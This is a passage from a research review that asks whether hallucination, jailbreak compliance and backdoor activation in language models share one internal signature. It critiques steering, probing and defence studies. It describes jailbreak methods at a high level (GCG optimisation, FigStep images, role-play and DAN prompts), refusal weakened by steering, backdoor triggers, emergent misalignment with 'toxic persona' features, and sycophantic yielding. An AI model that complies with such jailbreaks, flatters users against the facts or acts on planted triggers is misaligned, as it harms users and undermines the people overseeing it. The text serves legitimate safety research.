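Jin and colleagues derive two propositions. The first is that the two losses approach the same value when λ shrinks to zero, attention concentrates on the target token, and the scores of the attacker's chosen tokens dominate all others. The second is that the losses' gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input changes each loss fastest, align when λ is large. No single hallucination loss meets both conditions on λ, so even if both propositions were true, they would be about different losses. With λ near 0, the loss depends only on the attention that the target gets, while with λ at 100 it depends almost entirely on the attention that the other tokens get.

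The proof that the losses converge also assumes its conclusion. It sets the difference between them to zero, works out what attention weights that would require, and concludes that the losses converge. The jailbreak loss is also wrong, because it leaves the target token out of the sum that turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the target has a score of 20 and the other 31,999 tokens in the vocabulary have scores of 0. The paper's formula gives a loss of −20 + log 31,999 = −9.6, which is impossible because the negative logarithm of a probability can't be below zero. The correct loss is almost exactly 0. With a target score of 10 it is 0.90, so the jailbreak loss approaches zero only if the target's score keeps growing.

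A repaired proof would be weak evidence that the signatures overlap. It would show that both losses can approach zero, but the loss for any reply, even "Paris", approaches zero as the model becomes certain to give it.

The gradient proposition has a similar weakness. The two gradients share a term because both losses depend on the same attention weights. By the chain rule, any loss that depends on those weights, including the loss for saying "Paris", has a gradient that passes through them. The terms also don't quite match. In the jailbreak gradient, the shared term includes a factor for the content that attention carries from each token. The hallucination gradient has no such factor until the proof rewrites it in terms of the shared term.

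### Fifty prompts and two models

Jin and colleagues tested the propositions on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two models that accept images and text. They switched off the image input and used 50 commonsense questions. For the jailbreak loss, they added 20 exclamation marks to each question and used GCG to replace them over 80 steps. For the hallucination loss, they optimized attention towards a fixed position. Both losses fell steadily in both models.

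Optimization is supposed to lower a loss, so two falling curves are weak evidence that the losses are related. A better test would be to minimize only the jailbreak loss and check whether the hallucination loss also falls. The experiment also tracks only losses, and Jin and colleagues don't report whether the optimized prompts led to false or harmful answers.

The similarity of the gradients is more striking. In MiniGPT-4, the cosine between them was 0.934 with λ at 0.1 or 1, 0.939 at 10 and 0.968 at 100. But the proposition predicts alignment only for large λ, and the gradients were already closely aligned at 0.1. Something else probably makes them similar, perhaps that they come from the same model reading the same question. Jin and colleagues don't report a control for this, but researchers could run one by computing the gradient for a harmless target such as "Paris". If its cosine with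 the jailbreak gradient were also about 0.93, the similarity would not be specific to failures.

### Swapping the defences

Their other experiments are more informative because they measure behaviour. Jin and colleagues tested two methods for reducing hallucination (OPERA and VCD) and two jailbreak defences (Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static) against both hallucination and jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on HallusionBench, a set of 500 questions that includes visual illusions, and the percentage of successful FigStep attacks, which write the harmful request inside an image.

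| Method | Designed against | Correct answers, LLaVA-1.5 | Correct answers, MiniGPT-4 | Successful attacks, LLaVA-1.5 | Successful attacks, MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6 | 15.2 | 82.2 | 74.8 |
| OPERA | Hallucination | 42.8 | 41.2 | 34.8 | 27.4 |
| VCD | Hallucination | 35.6 | 33.2 | 30.6 | 25.2 |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4 | 30.4 | 36.4 | 28.6 |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2 | 28.6 | 27.8 | 23.6 |

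Every method helped with both hallucination and jailbreaks, and the results were similar on a second set of questions and a second attack. VCD, which was designed to reduce hallucination, blocked nearly as many attacks as the best jailbreak defence.

The jailbreak defences are both prompts, though, and the gain from them has a simpler explanation. AdaShield-Static tells the model to examine the image carefully, which is also good advice for judging a visual illusion. Goal Prioritization makes the model write down its thoughts before it answers, which could improve accuracy without any connection to safety. Testing a prompt with the same advice but no mention of harm would show how much of the gain comes from the safety instructions.

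OPERA and VCD can't be explained this way, but they change how a model uses images, so they may have interfered with its reading of the request that FigStep places in an image. Jin and colleagues don't report whether the models still followed harmless instructions written in images. Their two sets of experiments also don't support each other very well, because the gradient tests had the images switched off and the defence tests relied on them.

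### When truthfulness weakens refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that two methods for making a text model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, more truthful also made it comply with more harmful requests. (They are a different team from the Mahmoud and colleagues who studied backdoor features.) The methods were TruthX and the older inference-time intervention (ITI), which pushes the outputs of selected attention heads in a truthful direction. Both improved accuracy on TruthfulQA. If hallucination and jailbreak compliance came from one general weakness, the methods should have made the model harder to jailbreak.

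The team then looked for a single direction with the same effect. They fine-tuned a very small addition to the model on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers, which gave them a hallucination direction, then steered the model along it. In the table, negative strengths push the model away from hallucination. AdvBench and StrongReject are sets of harmful requests.

| Steering strength | Correct answers, TruthfulQA (%) | Harmful answers, StrongReject (%) | Harmful answers, AdvBench (%) |
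|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 40.9 | 27.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 61.3 | 68.7 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 66.5 | 74.8 |

Steering at −2 reduced safety only slightly but raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. Steering at −5 raised accuracy by 11.7 points, but the model complied with most of the harmful requests.

Some of the harmful answers may occur because steering disrupts the model. One reply from the steered model begins "I'm't excited to talk about a virus", which looks like a refusal that went wrong partway through. The team didn't steer with random directions of the same size, so we can't easily tell how much of the effect depends on this particular direction.

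The edits also may not make the model more truthful in general. The paper's example of a "truthful response" is an answer about crime rates, which the unedited model had refused to discuss. The edit seems to have made the model more willing to answer here, but the answer was probably a hallucination, because the rates it gives for four population groups repeat the same digits (3,444.6, 5,444.6, 2,444.9 and 1,444.9 per 100,000 people).

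### Which attention heads overlap

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads that contribute to both hallucination and refusal. To find them, they switched off one head at a time and measured how much the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer fell. Each head's score was

C = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer).

A positive score means the head favours the wrong answer. The scores come from 800 TruthfulQA questions. The same procedure produced scores for refusal, using refusals in place of the wrong answers and harmful replies in place of the right ones.

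They call the overlap between the two sets of heads "notable", but they don't list the heads or say how many each set contains. Without those numbers, readers can't compare the overlap with chance. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total. If half of them favoured wrong answers and an unrelated half favoured refusals, about 256 would do both by chance.

The method could also create some of the overlap. Both searches used the same multiple-choice template, which required the model to reply with only the letter A or B, so heads that help it choose between letters could appear in both sets. The refusal search also used 157 StrongReject prompts that the team had selected because steering along the hallucination direction had already jailbroken the model on them. Selecting prompts this way makes an overlap more likely.

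Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues also intervened on the 20 heads with the strongest overlap and found that the model then gave more harmful answers. This supports their claim that the heads contribute to refusal. If the heads are a shared component, the same intervention should also make the model more accurate on TruthfulQA, but they don't report whether it did. Weaker refusal also doesn't mean that the model stops recognising harm. *HARC* found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in some layers in five families of models.

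The team's proposed solution suggests that heads with both roles can contain separate features for each role. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the heads' outputs and identified features linked to refusal but not to wrong answers. They then fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions while blocking every update that would have changed those features. When 10% of the training data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers, comparable ordinary fine-tuning left the model complying with 55% of AdvBench requests. Protecting the refusal features reduced this to 4%, while protecting randomly chosen features reduced it only to 40%. The model learned the commonsense questions about equally well in all three cases. But the team didn't run TruthfulQA on these models, so the result doesn't show that the method avoids the original trade-off.

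### Shared components with opposite effects

If the same heads do promote both wrong answers and refusals, weakening them would reduce hallucination and increase jailbreak compliance. The two failures would share a cause, but that cause wouldn't be a general tendency to fail, which would make both more common.

Driving speed works the same way. A driver who speeds up arrives late less often but crashes more often. Speed affects both failures, but nobody would call it a general tendency to drive badly. Adding the two failures together would also hide its effect, because the fall in late arrivals would partly cancel out the rise in crashes.

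Across the seven strengths in the steering table, the rate of wrong answers on TruthfulQA and the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench have a correlation of −0.95. A one-factor model would therefore need loadings of opposite sign for the two failures. A detector trained to treat high values of the shared component as signs of hallucination would give successful jailbreaks lower scores than refused ones, so its AUROC for jailbreaks would be below 0.5.

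The sign of the relationship between hallucination and jailbreaks isn't the same in every study. In the *H-Neurons* experiment, turning up one set of neurons generally increased both harmful compliance and the acceptance of false premises. The difference may come from the kind of hallucination tested. Accepting a false premise means going along with the user, as complying with a harmful request does, whereas TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Claims about the relationship therefore need to specify the kind of hallucination.

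### Representational misalignment

Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *ARREST*, attribute factual and safety failures to one underlying problem, "representational misalignment". They define this as a difference between a base model's activations and those of a better-behaved reference model. They stress in an appendix that the term only names the measured difference.

The reference differs between the two failures. For safety, it is a version of the model trained with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. For factual accuracy, it is the base model with the correct answer in its prompt. The activations could differ from these references in unrelated ways, and both differences would count as representational misalignment, as would the difference between a model writing in English and one writing in French. The definition therefore groups the failures together without showing that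 they have anything in common.

ARREST corrects the activations at one layer. It first trains a separate probe on each layer and picks the layer where the base and reference activations are easiest to tell apart. A small network, the regulator, then learns to change the base model's activations until a second network can no longer distinguish them from the reference activations. This worked fairly well for both problems. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 13.8% to 47.0%, and the success rate of harmful requests from one benchmark fell from 53% to 19%.

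But Dasgupta and colleagues trained separate regulators for facts and for safety, so these results only show that the same method works on both. They tested transfer only between factual datasets and between safety datasets. They never applied a factual regulator to harmful requests or a safety regulator to factual questions, although either test would have been easy to add.

The transfer results the paper does report are mixed. A regulator trained on TruthfulQA lowered the model's accuracy on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, from 15.1% to 11.9%. But in 11 of 12 comparisons, a safety regulator trained on a different dataset blocked more harmful requests than the one trained on the dataset being tested. On AdvBench, for example, the regulator trained on AdvBench let through 46% of requests, while the other three let through 26% to 30%. The paper treats this as robustness,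 but it doesn't explain why training on the relevant data would make a regulator worse, which is surprising.

### Hallucination and sycophancy in medical models

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, including by abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophancy can be separated from hallucination in two models, Gemma-3-12B and MedGemma-1.5-4B. For each of the two failures, they built pairs of answers to questions about patient records. One answer in each pair kept to the record, and the other accepted a false claim or gave in to pressure. They used the pairs to find relevant attention heads and steering directions.

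Tripathi and colleagues scored the separation between the two problems from 0 to 100 in four ways: how few heads the problems shared, how far apart their directions were, how far apart their subspaces were, and whether steering against one problem left the other unaffected. The average score was 77.3 for Gemma and 87.0 for MedGemma, which the researchers interpret as clear separation.

The average hides differences between the four tests. Gemma scored 85.7 for separate heads and about the same on directions and subspaces, but 50.0 on steering. Steering against one failure still affected the other, even though the two looked distinct inside the model. MedGemma scored 97.6 for separate heads and 79.3 for steering. The steering score deserves the most weight because the other three describe only where the failures appear. A high score for separate heads is also easy to get, since two small sets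 of heads chosen at random would rarely overlap. Splitting the hallucination pairs in half and scoring the halves against each other would show how much separation the method finds within a single failure.

This study tests hallucination and sycophancy in very similar ways. In one hallucination test, the user says the record lists Endocrinology and that the model's answer, Medicine, is wrong. In the matching sycophancy test, the user says it is Endocrinology and tells the model to change its answer and agree. Both test whether the model accepts a false claim from a user. If the model's internal responses to the two tests really are separate, a single signature for all hallucinations and jailbreaks is less plausible. But the attention heads may instead be responding to differences in wording, such as the demand for agreement.

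### Spillover through a shared decision

In Gemma, steering one behaviour can affect another even when the two seem to use different parts of the model. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* that behaviours can interact through the model's final decision, such as whether to refuse or comply.

They used GPT-4 and Gemini to generate 100 requests in each of five categories that a model might refuse, including copyright violations, sexual content and deception. They gave each request to the model once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, then subtracted one activation from the other. For each category, they kept the two directions in which these differences varied most, which form a plane. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between two planes, the overlap is

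(cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2,

which is 1 for identical planes and 0 for planes at right angles.

Sharma and colleagues also measured the model's decision as log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY). They pooled the categories, found the two directions most closely correlated with this number, and called them the decision subspace. They calculated the overlap with and without these directions. In a separate test, they removed one category's whole plane from the activations and measured how much the decision shifted in each category.

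| Model | Overlap with decision directions | Overlap without them | Shift in the same category | Average shift in other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.833 | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.246 | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.301 | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 |

Removing a category's plane affected the other categories almost as much as the category itself. Removing random planes had effects at least 147 times smaller, but random planes are a weak control because they contain hardly any of the activation. A plane built from another strong contrast, such as formal and informal wording, would be a fairer comparison.

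The overlap figures only partly support the decision explanation. Sharma and colleagues argue that a shared decision signal makes the categories look more alike than they are, so removing the signal should reduce the overlap. Overlap fell in Llama, but the average overlap rose slightly in Gemma and Mistral. Overlap also predicted the size of the spillover only weakly, with correlations of 0.43 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.21 in Mistral.

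A second dataset, built from existing collections of harmful requests, provides a clearer example. In Gemma-2-9B, the plane for sexual content overlapped with the other seven planes by no more than 0.10 after the decision directions were removed. Yet removing the full plane lowered the refusal score by 3.7 to 4.0 in the other seven categories and by 4.2 in its own. A fall of 3.7 divides the odds of refusing by about 40. Removing the plane for disinformation slightly increased refusal in all eight categories. A category with more influence on the final decision can therefore strongly affect categories it otherwise has little in common with, without being affected as strongly in return.

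All these comparisons are between kinds of refusal. The team also studied sycophancy, but compared it only across topics such as maths and history, not with refusal. They had no hallucination data, so their study offers an explanation for overlap between failures but doesn't test it.

The explanation fits some of the other evidence. A model can decline to answer because a request is harmful or because it lacks the information. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature, for example, made Gemma 2 decline questions about people it had information on. If both reasons affect a single decision about whether to answer, an edit that favours answering will increase harmful compliance, but its effect on truthfulness will depend on the measure researchers use.

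If a model declines 40 out of 100 questions but could answer 30 of those correctly, an edit that makes it answer everything adds 30 correct answers and 10 false ones. The model would then seem more truthful on a benchmark that counts correct answers, but more prone to hallucination on one that counts false statements. This could explain how the trade-off study found better TruthfulQA scores alongside more harmful answers, but not why the defences that Jin and colleagues tested improved both accuracy and safety. It also doesn't rule out other shared influences, such as a persona that the model adopts.

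Sharma and colleagues' method could directly test whether a common decision leads a model to decline questions for lack of knowledge and to refuse harmful requests. Researchers would build one plane from each kind of prompt, then remove the planes one at a time and measure both behaviours. If the behaviours depend on a common decision, removing either plane should affect both.

### Backdoors and the other failures

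No published study appears to compare backdoor activation directly with hallucination, whether by testing the same detector on both, comparing their directions, or steering one and measuring the other. AbnorDetector covers both failures but trains a separate classifier for each, and the models in the MIP study had no backdoors.

*HalluProbe* (2026) comes closest to showing an overlap. It uses hallucinations to detect backdoors in models that read images. A backdoored model has seen the attacker's target word many times during training, so it is more likely to produce that word even without the trigger. HalluProbe makes the model hallucinate more and counts the hallucinated words. In a clean model these words vary with the image, but a backdoored model tends to repeat the target word. HalluProbe reports a backdoor if the most common hallucinated word appears sufficiently more often than the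 next. This shows that a backdoor can influence what a model hallucinates. It doesn't show that a triggered response and an ordinary hallucination look alike inside the model, because the test counts output words.

More evidence connects backdoors with harmful compliance, partly because many planted backdoors are designed to produce it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to harmful requests moved their activations away from those of other harmful requests and towards those of harmless ones. The PAIR jailbreaks in *HARC* similarly suppressed the model's harmfulness signal, but the DAN jailbreaks left it high. The trigger's effect is also the reverse of what we would expect if failures shared a signature, because it made the failing cases more like normal ones. A detector that had learned to recognise harmful requests would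 be more likely to miss those with the trigger.

The study of shared backdoor features by Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues had no harmless trigger for comparison. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined harmless triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. SAE features could identify the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the language. Separate features detected the trigger, carried its effect through the model and tracked the new language. If harmful backdoors work in similar stages, a detector may respond only to the trigger, not to the harmful behaviour.

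A direct comparison of backdoors and hallucination would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train a model to give false answers whenever a trigger appears, then compare its activations during those answers with its activations during ordinary hallucinations on similar questions. They would also need a second trigger that leads to correct answers in French, to control for the effect of a trigger itself. If a probe trained on the ordinary hallucinations detected the triggered falsehoods but not the French answers, that would be the first direct evidence of a signature shared by backdoors and hallucination.

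## What a shared dimension might represent

If a probe trained on one failure did detect the others, researchers would still have to work out what it was detecting, just as psychiatrists still disagree about what p represents. The model may have taken on a bad character, or its judgment of what is true or acceptable may have shifted. The signal might also have little to do with failure and simply mark text unlike the model's usual input.

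### Emergent misalignment

The idea of character comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the original experiment. Researchers fine-tuned models on code with security holes, and the models then gave toxic answers to ordinary prompts. Secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material, which is the more useful control because it is also insecure. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would provide insecure code without a warning.

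In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the internal cause of such misalignment in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of it, each on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned.

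The team then split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million SAE features and ranked them by how much their average activity rose after the bad training. They steered the model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest is usually active on the speech of morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. Role-play jailbreaks also activated it strongly, so the feature links a failure caused by training to one caused by a prompt.

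Wang and colleagues attribute this to what models learn before fine-tuning, when training on a large amount of text teaches them to write as many characters, including villains. Fine-tuning can easily make bad advice more probable by strengthening a villain character, but this also strengthens the villain's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. When they searched a million web documents for the features' origins, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the explanation, but testing whether such stories are necessary would require training a model without them.

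Hallucination fits less well, because steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate. Steering with a different feature, associated with sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors. The main persona features had more similar directions than random features did, but the directions were not the same. This suggests that the model has several related personas, and that different ones produce criminal advice and factual errors.

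### One character behind three failures

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that character links emergent misalignment, backdoors and jailbreaks. They fine-tuned two models on answers that GPT-5 wrote in an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character, with 6,000 answers for each character in each of three subjects. The hallucinating character confidently makes things up.

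To test jailbreaks, the team framed 100 harmful requests to suit the character. They also trained backdoored versions on 500 questions with a trigger, answered in character, and 500 without one, answered normally. The table shows how often, in percent, the models gave usable harmful instructions.

| Model | Version | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
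| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained in character | 76 | 56 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Backdoored, with trigger | 89 | 58 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Trained in character | 81 | 45 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Backdoored, with trigger | 95 | 44 | 88 |

The hallucinating column is the most relevant to whether these failures share a signature. Models that had learned to invent facts about health or cars helped with harmful requests almost as often as models that had learned to be evil.

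Some of this could be a side effect of fine-tuning, which can weaken refusal even when the data are harmless. Su and colleagues don't report the same jailbreaks on models trained on correct answers. The backdoored versions are only a partial control. Without the trigger, they still refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests, but their training sets were much smaller, and half of the answers in them were normal. The scoring may also have favoured the hallucinating models, because another language model rated whether the instructions were usable and may have passed some that were invented.

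The experiment's design also links the failures, since the same character answers produced the misalignment, the backdoor and the weakness to jailbreaks. A model that has learned to make things up differs from one that lacks a fact. Character can't easily explain why a model gets an obscure birthday wrong, or why a trigger makes it produce random tokens.

For internal evidence, the team used persona vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and subtract the average activations of the two sets of answers:

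v = h̄₊ − h̄₋.

Activations lay further along the evil vector during successful jailbreaks than during failed requests, and the backdoor trigger had a similar effect. But a successful jailbreak produces harmful text and a failed request produces a refusal, so the vector would separate the two cases whether or not character caused the difference. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They tested only the evil vector, and only in Qwen. Subtracting that vector from the hallucinating model and counting harmful answers would test whether the two traits share a cause.

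### Whether bad traits move together

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) did intervene with a hallucination vector in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers while adding the vector to the models' activations, then removed it for testing. The vector is meant to supply the trait during training so that the weights don't need to learn it.

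Applying the hallucination vector at full strength reduced the three fine-tuned models' compliance with harmful HarmBench requests from 61% to 22%, from 72% to 4% and from 91% to 6%. The models still scored at least 70 out of 100 for hallucination, so the vector affected refusal more than it affected hallucination. The equivalent experiment with sycophancy changed compliance only slightly, and not always in the same direction.

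These are single runs, and Tang and colleagues did not try adding a random vector during the hallucination training. On another benchmark, XSTest, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of unsafe prompts. Even so, the drops on HarmBench are very large.

The link may again be the decision whether to answer. An assistant that invents an answer to every question never declines one, so training on its answers could weaken refusal generally. This would also help to explain why the relationship between hallucination and harmful compliance varies in sign. Here, hallucination training made harmful compliance more common, but so did steering Llama-3-8B away from hallucination in the trade-off study. Both changes could have made the model more willing to answer.

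If models had a general bad character, many other traits should also rise together. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits one at a time in three models, using instructions, examples and two kinds of training, and measured how the others changed. The other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one.

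They then ran a factor analysis of 19 traits, using 73 to 89 altered versions of each model in place of human subjects. It gave three factors that together explained about half of the variance. One factor grouped sycophancy with narcissism and power-seeking, another had caring about the user and punitiveness at opposite ends, and the third grouped honesty with cooperation and rule-based ethics. The same factors appeared in all three models.

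This is weak evidence against a single general factor, because the method was unlikely to find one. Hunter and colleagues used a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and tends to split a general factor among them. Even if they had let the factors correlate, three would have been too few to test for a general factor above them. The 19 traits also did not include hallucination or compliance with harmful requests.

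Before the factor analysis, the team subtracted the average change for each way of raising a trait. That average is also informative, because models tended to drift in a characteristic way whatever the training was for. Qwen3.5-9B drifted back towards its state before it was trained as an assistant. A villainous character would not explain why training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests.

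Drift from fine-tuning also makes directions look alike. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on a different trait, and measured how far each copy's activations had moved from the original model's. All 276 cosines between these directions were positive, even for behaviourally opposite traits. A shared fine-tuning axis accounted for about 52% of each direction's length, which alone would give two otherwise unrelated directions a cosine of about 0.52² = 0.27. The original model is a shared baseline here, just as a shared set of normal prompts would be.

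Persona vectors avoid this problem because both sets of answers come from one model. But researchers make both the evil and the hallucinating vector by telling a model to act a part, so some of their overlap may come from the acting. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that a feature for elaborate, dramatic prose is among the ten features most similar to each vector. Comparing them with a vector for a harmless part, such as a pirate who gives good advice, would help show how much of the overlap comes from acting.

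Other work suggests that the traits are at least partly separate. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that the evil vector reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens of pretraining, while the humour vector was barely usable at the end of pretraining. The paper did not study hallucination. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) added persona vectors in pairs and found that some pairs weakened both traits. This suggests that those traits are separate, because two directions for the same tendency should reinforce each other. But the traits may also have weakened just because two strong vectors together disrupt the model.

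### One axis for the good and the true

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) proposes that models judge what is good and what is true along one axis. If this is right, a false answer and a harmful one could both begin with a distorted judgment. This is speculative, because the researchers did not test jailbreaks or backdoors.

In one study, researchers asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 statements on topics such as abortion. They identified the direction along which its activations varied most just before it answered, and the model's position along that direction correlated at 0.89 with its decisions. Steering along this direction also changed how positively the model rated news headlines. Steering affected the choice between "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana", so the direction didn't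 just represent a preference for one answer over another.

Next, they derived a separate axis from true and false statements about the order of the alphabet. When they scored these statements on both axes, the scores correlated at 0.995, which they describe as near-perfect alignment. But the axes had a cosine similarity of only 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees. Both numbers can be right because the statements form two well-separated groups. If the groups are 10 standard deviations apart on the truth axis, an axis at 50 degrees to it still separates them by 6.4 standard deviations, and the scores on the two axes correlate at about 0.97. The high correlation therefore reflects the gap between the groups more than the similarity of the axes' directions.

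The steering results are stronger evidence. The researchers gave models yes-or-no questions and had them reason before answering. When steered towards the wrong answer, the models often wrote reasoning that supported it. For example, one model wrote that i comes before h to justify the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet. On questions from TruthfulQA, steering made this consistent but false reasoning more common in all eight models tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

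So the axis can cause false statements, and evaluation could be a shared cause of failures without being a signature of them. The axis would make a poor failure detector because a high value means that the model accepts a claim, which is correct if the claim is true and an error if it's false. Suppose half of a model's errors are falsehoods it accepts and half are truths it rejects, while half of its correct answers are truths it accepts and half are falsehoods it rejects. A detector that reads this axis would then have an AUROC of about 0.5. In the smallest model, the axis predicted the model's own answers with an AUROC of 0.999 but the correct answers with only 0.719.

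Distorted judgment fits some jailbreaks, such as the PAIR prompts in *HARC*, which suppressed the harmfulness signal, but not the DAN prompts, which left it high. Lu, Song and Wang also expect the axis to matter little for questions that don't call for a verdict, such as 3 + 8. Asking for someone's birthday is another such question, so this explanation doesn't cover a standard example of hallucination. It also doesn't cover backdoors that print a fixed sentence.

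### Unfamiliar input

A simpler hypothesis is that the shared signal marks unusual text or processing. Strings of odd characters, planted triggers and the names of obscure people are all rare in training data. They may push activations out of their normal range, and a detector could respond to that shift without detecting any failure. Several earlier results fit this hypothesis. Melo and colleagues' detector worked almost as well when they disturbed the model with random noise, and it recognised trigger phrases in models with no reported backdoor. Kadali and Papalexakis found that jailbreak prompts look different from ordinary ones even inside models without safety training.

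Researchers can measure how unusual an activation h is by its distance from the average normal activation μ, adjusted for how much activations usually vary:

D² = (h − μ)·Σ⁻¹(h − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal activations. Distance has no direction. If normal activations vary equally around (0, 0, 0), then (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) are equally unusual but lie at right angles. A linear probe trained on one would miss the other, while a detector that knew only what normal text looks like would catch both. If unfamiliarity is all that the failures share, such a detector should find hallucinations, jailbreaks and triggers without having seen a single failure. Linear probes would transfer only if the model also represented unfamiliarity itself along one direction.

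If the shared dimension represents unfamiliar text, odd but harmless prompts should set off the same detectors. A cooking question that ends in random characters should score about as high as a jailbreak with a similar ending, and a correct answer about an obscure village should also score high. The detectors should miss well-known myths and plainly worded questions about weapons, because both are familiar text. AbnorDetector's poor accuracy on TruthfulQA, which is full of common misconceptions, fits this prediction, though the other hallucination datasets it was tested on may have been easier for other reasons.

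No study has tested this hypothesis directly on all three failures. The closest evidence is in *The Assistant Axis*. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The main dimension of variation ran from roles close to the default assistant, such as reviewer and consultant, to roles far from it, such as ghost and bard. In simulated conversations, coding questions kept the models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it, although none of these involved a jailbreak attempt. A detector that treated distance from the assistant as a sign of attack would raise false alarms on these conversations.

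The further a model was from the assistant after playing a role, the more often it tended to answer a harmful question next (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation). But the "demon" role led to more harmful answers than the "angel" role, although both were about equally far from the assistant. Unfamiliarity alone does not easily explain this difference, which suggests that the particular character matters too.

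Steering Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant also made it invent a birthplace and years of work experience, so the same movement can produce false responses as well as harmful ones. When Lu, Gallagher and colleagues limited how far activations could move, harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and scores on tests of ability did not drop. The axis measures more than how strange a text is, because someone describing their loneliness may use ordinary words.

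Unfamiliarity is a better explanation for why detectors respond than for why models fail. In Ball and colleagues' steering tests, random vectors made models comply with harmful requests much less often than jailbreak vectors did, which suggests that disturbing a model is usually not enough to make it comply.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Researchers could compare the explanations using only cases where the model answers correctly and harmlessly. The table shows, for each comparison, whether a shared signal should differ between the two sides.

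| Comparison | Character | Evaluation | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names the capital of France while playing a villain, or while playing a teacher | Yes | No | No |
| It accepts a true statement, or rejects a false one | No | Yes | No |
| It answers a cooking question with random characters at the end, or without them | No | No | Yes |

The villain and the teacher should use equally plain language, or style could make one more unusual than the other. The false statements should be common myths, so they are about as familiar as the true ones. A signal that differs in two of the comparisons would be a mixture, which is quite likely because villains often appear in dramatic prose.

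Steering would then show whether the signal affects behaviour. If it represents character, turning it up should change the model's tone and its advice on unrelated subjects. If it represents evaluation, turning it up should make the model more likely to agree that a person was born in July, but have little effect on the date the model gives when asked for the birthday. If it only marks unfamiliar input, turning it up should make detectors report more failures, but increase false or harmful answers no more than a random vector of the same size would.

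## Whether failure rates rise and fall together across models

Researchers can also look for a general factor by comparing failure rates across models, without examining their internals. If models that hallucinate more also comply with more jailbreaks, one factor might explain both rates, much as the p factor is supposed to do for mental disorders. Two studies from 2026 looked for such a factor in safety test results. One found a single factor, and the other found that three were needed.

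### One component for 37 behaviours

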